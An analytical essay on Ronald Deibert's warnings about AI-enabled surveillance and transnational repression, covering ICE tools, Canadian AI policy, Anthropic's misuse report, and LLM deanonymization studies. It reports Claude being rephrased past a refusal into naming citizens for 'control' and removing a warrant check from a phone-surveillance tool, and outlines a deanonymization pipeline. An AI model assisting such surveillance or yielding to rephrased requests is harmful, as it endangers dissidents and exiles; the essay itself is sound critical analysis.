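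Reporting supports Deibert's list of tools better than his description of the spending. ICE's $85 billion combined an annual budget of about $10 billion with $75 billion that Congress approved in 2025 for use over several years. Of that $75 billion, $45 billion was for detention. Deibert links to a *Wired* article about an agreement that lets the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, buy up to $1 billion of software and services from Palantir. Even if ICE used all of it, that would be little more than 1% of the $85 billion. Software is cheap compared with detention centres, so its share of the budget is a poor guide to how much an agency can find out about people.

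Two of the tools ICE pays for are Mobile Fortify and ELITE. With Mobile Fortify, an officer photographs someone in the street and the app searches government databases for a matching face. The news site 404 Media revealed the app in 2025 and later described ELITE, a Palantir tool that joins records from several agencies, marks possible deportation targets on a map and scores how likely each person is to be at a given address. The score helps officers find people already on a list but does not predict whether they will commit a crime.

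The Department of Homeland Security has defended Mobile Fortify as a lawful way to check identity and immigration status. ICE has to identify people before it can enforce immigration law, and a reliable check could spare a citizen from detention. But officers may trust the app over better evidence. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, said in 2025 that ICE officials had described a match as definitive, even if a birth certificate contradicts it. If officers follow that rule, a person the app misidentifies cannot correct the mistake on the spot.

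Deibert writes that a "techno-fascist fusion" of companies and the executive branch "appears to be developing", which could be used against political dissent as well as immigrants. "Techno-fascist" is his characterisation, which the contracts cannot prove. ICE has been a Palantir customer since 2014, when Barack Obama was president. That history weakens the suggestion that the fusion is entirely new, but supports his older warning that a tool bought under one government remains available to the next.

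### Courts, disclosure and elections

Like Deibert, Privacy International applies the word "authoritarian" to what elected governments do with these tools. Its *The ‘Authoritarian Use of Technology’* (2026) includes Britain, Brazil and Israel among its examples for facial recognition. Glasius judges the practice rather than the regime, but the practice is much easier to stop in some places than in others.

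In Xinjiang, people whom the platform flags have no right to a lawyer, and no independent court or newspaper can examine the system. Outsiders learned how it worked from leaks and a copied app. In Los Angeles, the police used Palantir software in a programme called Operation LASER to identify "chronic offenders" and likely areas of gun crime. It reportedly drew on sources far removed from policing, such as utility bills and pizza chains' phone records. Residents campaigned against it, the department's inspector general published serious criticisms, and members of a civilian oversight panel questioned whether it worked. The police closed the programme in April 2019.

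Canadian judges can exclude evidence that police obtained unconstitutionally, but only if the defendant learns how police obtained it and can afford to challenge it. Someone police stop but never charge may not get that chance. Journalists revealed Clearview's use in Canada, and the regulators' findings followed. Disclosure therefore matters more than the formal existence of courts, because judges cannot rule on a tool they don't know police are using.

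US immigration enforcement is a harder case for the view that democracy corrects itself. Journalists have described the tools in detail, and Illinois and Chicago sued the federal government in January 2026 over tactics that included face scanning. But ICE can deport people before a court rules on how officers identified them. Noncitizens can do little through elections, because they cannot vote in federal ones and Trump won in 2024 after promising mass deportations. A majority can approve of surveillance that falls mainly on other people, which is a reason for limits that don't depend on election results.

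### What Deibert means by restraint

Deibert's guiding principle is restraint, meaning that law and independent oversight should limit what governments and companies can do with surveillance tools. He takes it from a republican tradition in political thought that seeks to prevent any person or institution from holding unchecked power. He told the Munk School that individuals also need to restrain their appetite for data and their anger online.

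In *Reset*, Deibert mostly proposes institutional changes. Companies would collect less data, encrypt what they kept and share it with governments only under the supervision of independent bodies that could impose serious penalties. Oversight agencies would get more money and authority. Diamond finds this persuasive but "still partial", and wants a more detailed plan for regulating algorithms and breaking the largest companies' hold on the market.

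In his testimony, Deibert asked Canada to regulate AI "particularly among public agencies" and to consult the people it affects. He also called for independent audits of all technology platforms and an end to AI cooperation with governments known to repress people abroad.

Audits would help most with errors. An auditor could test how often a face search picks the wrong person, or whether a forecast sends patrols to the same neighbourhood regardless of crime. But an audit of accuracy would not settle whether police should scan a protest at all. Citizen Lab's report addresses that more directly, recommending that police get a judge's permission before using algorithmic surveillance at public gatherings. It also recommends that police stop using predictions to justify detaining anyone, and calls for a moratorium on software that processes historic police data in bulk until a judicial inquiry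 has reviewed it. Police would have to disclose every such tool they use, develop or buy.

The ban on cooperation is the least developed of Deibert's proposals. He objects to a memorandum that Canada signed with the United Arab Emirates, which he says has a long record of digital repression abroad. In the same testimony, he calls China and India major perpetrators and the United States a major enabler. A ban that applied to all of these countries would bar Canada from cooperating with the world's two leading AI powers and a country with which it is negotiating a trade agreement. A narrower ban on sharing surveillance technology and police data would be easier to defend, because those forms of cooperation are the most likely to help a government find its critics.

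### The dispute with Evan Solomon

Evan Solomon became Canada's first minister of artificial intelligence in May 2025. In a speech that June, he said that Canada had put too much emphasis on warnings and regulation and should concentrate on getting the economic benefits of AI. Part of his argument was that the United States and China were unwilling to accept constraints, so a medium-sized country that acted alone might burden its own companies without making AI safer. He still wanted narrow rules to protect people's data and privacy.

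Deibert replied in the *Globe and Mail* that September. According to Citizen Lab's *Canada’s New Minister of AI Must Not Be Naive to Its Harms* (2025), he argued that AI's efficiency can make it harmful, and that the minister should be reducing the risks "rather than naively championing the tech behind it all". He then refused to take part in Solomon's 30-day public consultation on AI. "I don't want to lend credibility to such flawed processes by participating", he said in Citizen Lab's *Evan Solomon Wants Canada to Trust AI. Can We Trust Evan Solomon?* (2026). He wanted companies to be much more open and Canada to update its privacy laws.

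Solomon's argument about competitiveness is somewhat persuasive for commercial AI but much less relevant to police surveillance. Requiring a judge's approval for a facial recognition search would not slow a company that maps farmers' soil, one of the minister's favourite examples. Canada also doesn't need the United States or China to agree before it decides what the RCMP may do. Deibert weakens his case by treating every use of AI as part of one problem, because his strongest evidence concerns what governments do to people who cannot refuse.

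The government published its strategy, *AI for All*, in June 2026 after receiving more than 11,000 submissions. *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* sets a target of raising business use of AI from 12% to 60% by 2034. In it, the government promised "pragmatic regulation" that would not smother innovation, and said that public trust required modern privacy and online safety laws. This moved somewhat towards Deibert's position by treating protection as a condition for adoption. However, CFA's *Ottawa's AI strategy includes more than $2.3-billion for training, adoption and startups* reported that the strategy gave no further detail on legislation to prevent AI harms. The government also plans to be a major customer of Canadian AI companies, which gives it a commercial interest in the industry it has to regulate.

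In November 2026 a UN human rights body found that a proposed Canadian surveillance law violates international human rights standards, according to the Canadian Civil Liberties Association's *UN Human Rights Watchdog Finds Proposed Surveillance Law (Bill C-22) Runs Afoul* (2026).

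## Generative AI and the claim that it will amplify repression

In testimony to Canadian MPs in March 2026, Deibert called it "certain that AI will increase the scale, speed, and precision" of transnational repression. He uses this term for states reaching across borders to silence critics, mostly exiles, asylum seekers and other members of a diaspora. Digital transnational repression is the part that uses digital tools, such as hacking a phone or organising online harassment. It can also prepare the way for violence. Saudi intelligence infected the phone of Omar Abdulaziz, a dissident living in Canada, and could eavesdrop on his conversations with the journalist Jamal Khashoggi for months before Khashoggi's murder in 2018.

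That operation needed no AI. Deibert expects large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, to make such work easier. They could summarise stolen and public data about a person, identify people who post under pseudonyms, and help produce fake media for harassment campaigns. He also suspects that governments may be demanding the user data that AI companies hold. The public evidence is strongest for summarising data and weakest for these demands.

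### Turning scattered data into files on people

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which appeared six months after Deibert testified, is the best evidence. It describes surveillance operations that the company, which makes the Claude models, found and shut down between January and July. Anthropic had records of what the operators asked Claude to do, which outside researchers rarely see. The table gives five cases.

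| Target | What the operators used Claude for | Who Anthropic thinks they were |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghurs in Syria | Profiling members of over 100 WhatsApp groups and recruiting informants | A contractor for Chinese state security (low confidence) |
| Religious figures across Asia | Writing dossiers that noted anything usable as leverage | A group aligned with the Chinese government |
| Chinese dissidents and foreign media | Scoring 15 to 30 or more articles a day for political sensitivity | A contractor for Chinese government clients (medium confidence) |
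| Iranian opposition | Analysing 155,216 tweets and naming 39 accounts | Units linked to Iranian security agencies (high confidence) |
| Phone users in Mali | Writing interception software for networks with about 25 million SIM cards | Probably one consultant working with state intelligence |

The Syrian operation is close to what Deibert described. The operator collected group messages with other software, then had Claude match identities across platforms and pick out people who might be open to pressure, including those in financial trouble or with relatives still in Xinjiang. The operator knew no Arabic. Claude drafted messages to possible informants in Syrian Arabic and translated their replies as they arrived. Anthropic says that in the religious affairs case, a single office was producing thousands of investigations a month, work that had once occupied many teams of analysts.

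In one case, a local state security bureau in China asked Claude for the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. Anthropic called this kind of scouting the most serious part of the operation, but did not report that anyone used the information to follow or attack a marcher.

These cases support Deibert's claims about scale and speed, but they provide little evidence about precision because none shows how often Claude's judgments about people were right. *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (Sabin, 2026) reports a narrower claim than Deibert's from Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, who thinks AI is making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient without fundamentally changing whom governments target.

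Claude's refusals did not reliably stop users. It refused to write one weekly report on "stability maintenance", the Chinese state's term for suppressing unrest. When the user rephrased the request, Claude named 10 private citizens for "control", which could mean intercepting their petitions, coercive questioning or close monitoring. Anthropic banned the accounts in every case, but the ban could not shut down the Malian platform because it ran on local models. The operators had also not used Anthropic's most powerful models, which suggests that a government could do much of this with a model it downloads.

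In October, Citizen Lab researchers Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen (2026) responded to the report in *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression*, calling on AI companies to help curb such misuse. Every case they discussed came from Anthropic, as the news site anoni.net notes in *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026). The researchers valued the operational detail because earlier warnings had mostly reasoned from what the technology could do. They also cautioned that one company can report only what it detects on its own service, and that the cases did not prove that online scouting had led to physical attacks.

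The researchers' most practical suggestion is that companies look for combinations of requests, such as one user monitoring a community, locating its members, inferring their politics and listing their weaknesses. Requests to summarise a Telegram channel or locate a building look harmless on their own. The researchers also want companies to warn the communities affected. Google and Apple already notify users whom state hackers target, but an exile profiled in a dossier written by Claude may never have used Claude, so Anthropic would have to reach people who are not its customers.

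### Identifying people who post under pseudonyms

Deibert told the MPs that LLMs can "rapidly and effectively deanonymize social media users", and that this may endanger activists who criticised a government under a pseudonym years ago. He linked to a 2026 study by Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*.

The researchers first tested 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose identities they could check because the users had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They had an LLM summarise each user's posts, removed names, account handles and other direct identifiers from the summary, and gave the result to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent named the right person in 226 cases and the wrong one in 25. In nearly all the others it gave no name. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

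A larger test worked the other way, starting with 987 LinkedIn profiles and searching for each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. One LLM extracted personal details from the posts, and a search program used them to find the 100 most similar accounts. A second LLM selected the likeliest match, and a third checked it and scored its confidence. When the researchers accepted only the most confident matches, so that 99% of them were correct, the system found 45.1% of the people. An older method that compared lists of attributes, such as employers and programming languages, found 0.1%.

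The LLMs found clues that a good investigator would also notice, but cheaply enough to search for thousands of people. A government with a list of known exiles might have an easier job than the researchers did, because it would have fewer accounts to search. At 90% accuracy, the researchers' system found 68.3% of people when it searched 1,000 accounts and 55.2% when it searched 89,000.

The main weakness is the choice of test subjects. Someone who links a forum account to a LinkedIn page probably isn't trying to hide, and the researchers acknowledge that such people are probably easier to find. A dissident who never mentions a job or a city reveals much less identifying information. When the researchers tried to match people's posts in one Reddit film forum with their posts in others, using only comments about films, they matched just 2.8% of people at 99% accuracy. The success rate rose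 sharply for people who had discussed many of the same films in both places.

The researchers also tested the agent on interview transcripts that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. The agent named 11 of the 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, and nine of those names appeared to be correct. The researchers had to judge the matches themselves because they had no list of the real names.

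The study therefore supports Deibert's warning about old posts, particularly for people who wrote a lot and weren't careful. It did not test activists or show a government using the method. Anthropic reported that an Iranian unit had used Claude to build a tool for unmasking users of a messaging service, but did not say how well the tool worked.

### Fake media and harassment

Deibert cited the Citizen Lab's work on an operation it calls PRISONBREAK as evidence that people already use AI in influence campaigns. In *We Say You Want a Revolution*, Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues (2025) studied more than 50 fake accounts on X that urged Iranians to overthrow their government. The accounts dated from 2023 but posted almost nothing until January 2025.

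On June 23, 2025, during Israel's 12-day war with Iran, the Israeli military bombed Evin Prison in Tehran, where Iran holds political prisoners. At 12:05 p.m., while the strikes were reportedly still going on, one of the network's accounts posted an AI-generated video that appeared to show the bombing. Several international news outlets republished it as real. The network then told people in Tehran that the area was safe and called on them to free the prisoners.

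The researchers had high confidence that the accounts were fake and coordinated, but said they could not conclusively attribute the operation to anyone. They thought an Israeli government agency or a closely supervised contractor was most likely responsible, because the video's timing suggested advance knowledge of the strikes and the posting hours fitted a working day in the region. They rated US involvement less likely.

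PRISONBREAK is good evidence that AI can produce a convincing fake quickly enough to influence news coverage, but weaker evidence that such fakes change what people do. One call to go to the prison received 46,000 views, but the others attracted almost no attention, and the researchers concluded that the campaign had failed to bring people there. The network used AI routinely, but it also reposted several protest videos that other accounts had published days earlier, which requires no AI.

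The operation also falls outside Deibert's definition of transnational repression, since it tried to stir up dissent in another country. It could still have endangered dissidents, because the network shared an AI-generated music video in which three Iranian singers appeared to call for revolution. All three live in Iran and had already been to prison for supporting protests.

Evidence about fakes aimed at exiles comes mostly from AI companies and the people targeted. NTD's *A CCP Official Turned to ChatGPT for Help* reports that OpenAI exposed an international intimidation campaign after finding that a Chinese official had used ChatGPT. Chinascope describes what appears to be the same campaign. In its account, operatives posed as US immigration officials to frighten dissidents and used AI to generate false reports of deaths. They also sent a social media company forged US county court papers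 to get a dissident's account closed, but the company did not close it. Forgery and impersonation are old methods, so here AI mainly lets one office produce more fakes, in more languages.

### What governments can demand from AI companies

Deibert bases his suspicion about user data on AI companies' own reports of misuse. If a company can discover that a user is planning a cyberattack, it can examine what people type into its chatbot. Deibert told the MPs that this raises the question of how far AI companies may be complying with secret government orders to hand over such information. He gave no example, and his testimony contains no evidence that a government has used chatbot records against a dissident.

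The concern is still reasonable. People tell chatbots about their health, politics and plans, and the companies keep much of it, the same pattern Deibert described with social media in 2019. Anthropic says it shared intelligence from its investigations with authorities where appropriate. Passing on evidence about spies is very different from obeying a secret order about a journalist, but it shows that companies can extract and share chat records. Secret orders, if they exist, would leave few public traces, so the lack of known cases is only weak reassurance.

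Deibert also used Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon to show how a government can pressure an AI company. Anthropic had sought assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a "supply chain risk". Anthropic had just sued when Deibert testified. He predicted that, whatever the outcome, the case would show other companies the consequences of refusing a government's demands.

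The courts have since split. In August 2026, a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25, an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November.

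So far, this supports Deibert's prediction about the consequences of refusing, but not his suspicion about user data, because the two sides were arguing over how the military could use the model and nobody was asking for customers' conversations.

### Why predicting dissent produces so many errors

Several scholars think warnings like Deibert's overrate what AI can do for a dictator. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that any system for predicting who is dangerous must accept more false alarms to miss fewer opponents. Police face the same tradeoff when they set the threshold for a face search, but it is especially severe when predicting dissent because active dissidents are so rare.

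Suppose a country has 10 million people, 1,000 of whom are organising protests, and the police can choose between two settings.

| Setting | Organisers flagged | Organisers missed | Other people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose: finds 90% of organisers, wrongly flags 1% of others | 900 | 100 | about 100,000 |
| Strict: finds 50% of organisers, wrongly flags 0.01% of others | 500 | 500 | about 1,000 |

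With the loose setting, fewer than one in 100 of the people flagged is an organiser. The police could not investigate all of these people properly, and detaining them all would make many new enemies. The strict setting gives the police a manageable list of people, a third of whom are organisers, but it misses half the organisers.

Anastasopoulos and Lian give two further reasons to doubt the predictions. People who know they are being watched change their behaviour, for example by using code words or leaving their phones at home, so a model trained on dissidents' past behaviour becomes less useful. Officials also manipulate the data to please their superiors. During the pandemic, China gave each resident a coloured health code that determined whether they could travel. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank customers' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest.

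They conclude that a perfect police state is "mathematically out of reach". That seems right, but a government can do a lot of harm with an imperfect one. A better model could improve both error rates at once. If it found 90% of the organisers while wrongly flagging only 0.01% of everyone else, almost half the people on its list would be organisers. LLMs could also make it cheaper to check a long list. Lermen and colleagues paid $1 to $4 per person for a different kind of search. At that rate, checking 100,000 people again would cost at most about $400,000. The second check would help only if it drew on new information, since otherwise it might repeat the mistakes of the first.

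Much of the repression Deibert describes does not involve prediction. The Chinese operators in Anthropic's report already knew they wanted information on Tibetan leaders, Uyghur journalists and the organisers of Tiananmen commemorations. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI can help a government identify known individuals and sort through leads. Their argument is much stronger against systems that search a whole population for unknown opponents. It also applies to unmasking pseudonymous critics when few of the accounts examined belong to anyone the government is looking for.

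### The mixed results in China

China should be the best place to find out whether AI makes an authoritarian government more secure. In *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) find the evidence ambiguous. Digital surveillance has made it harder to organise anonymously, and they think the system in Xinjiang works as intended. But the China Dissent Monitor, a project that counts protests, has recorded a continuing rise in public dissent. In 2022, frustration with lockdowns led to nationwide protests in which people held up blank sheets of paper and some directly criticised the national leadership.

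They suggest that surveillance makes protesting riskier without removing the reasons for it. Unpaid workers still want their wages, and censorship may also reduce their trust in the government.

This is a good argument against the idea that AI gives a government complete control. It doesn't show how many protests there would have been without the technology, as the authors recognise when they say that surveillance may well be suppressing some dissent. A strike over unpaid wages also threatens the Communist Party much less than a national opposition movement would, so the number of protests could rise while the Party's hold on power remained secure.

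Carrozza and colleagues are more worried about countries that are becoming authoritarian now. China built its system over decades on top of a huge network of police stations, neighbourhood committees and local officials. Other governments can buy parts of such a system ready-made. The Malian case, which Anthropic disclosed three months later, suggests that they may not need a large supplier, since one consultant with a Claude subscription did most of the engineering. At the user's request, Claude also removed the warrant check from the part of the platform that writes a dossier on any phone number. The case supports Deibert's expectation that AI will spread surveillance to more governments, although Anthropic's account does not show what Mali's security services did with the platform.

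### False alarms and fear

A surveillance system that often makes mistakes can still silence people who believe it is watching them. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether a guard is looking. They think the effect is fragile. Once people see the system fail, they may lose their fear of it, and a government that has frightened everyone into pretending to be loyal no longer knows what they think.

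Research on chilling effects, in which people hold back from lawful activity because they fear the consequences, suggests that such fear can strongly affect behaviour while it lasts. In *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney examined traffic to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after Edward Snowden's leaks began in June 2013. Views dropped immediately afterwards, and the change in the longer-term trend suggested a lasting effect. News of the surveillance was apparently enough to deter readers, without any algorithm having to flag them. However, page views cannot show why any particular person stayed away, and reading an encyclopedia is very different from organising a protest.

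The Citizen Lab's interviews are closer to Deibert's subject. Its researchers interviewed victims of digital transnational repression for reports published in 2022 and 2024. Deibert told the MPs that many had withdrawn from their diaspora communities because they were too afraid to speak, and that some had given up devices and apps because they could no longer judge which were safe. The interviews explain well how repression affects its victims, but the researchers chose people whom governments had already targeted, so the interviews can't show how common this fear is among exiles in general. They also don't isolate the effect of AI.

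Exiles also have reasons for fear that do not depend on advanced technology. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists interviewed 105 Chinese exiles whom the authorities had targeted in 23 countries. Half said that officials in China had interrogated or intimidated their relatives, often within hours of a protest abroad, according to CIVICUS Lens' *Transnational repression*. An exile who hears of this may skip the next protest, whether or not an algorithm identified the right family.

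This weakens the argument about errors when the targets live abroad. A government has to worry about false alarms at home because innocent people it punishes may turn against it, as they did in China in 2022. Frightening the wrong person abroad is much less likely to cause such a backlash. Deibert says that repressive governments consider the country where a target lives mainly when judging the political or diplomatic consequences of getting caught. If those consequences are minor, they have little reason to be precise.
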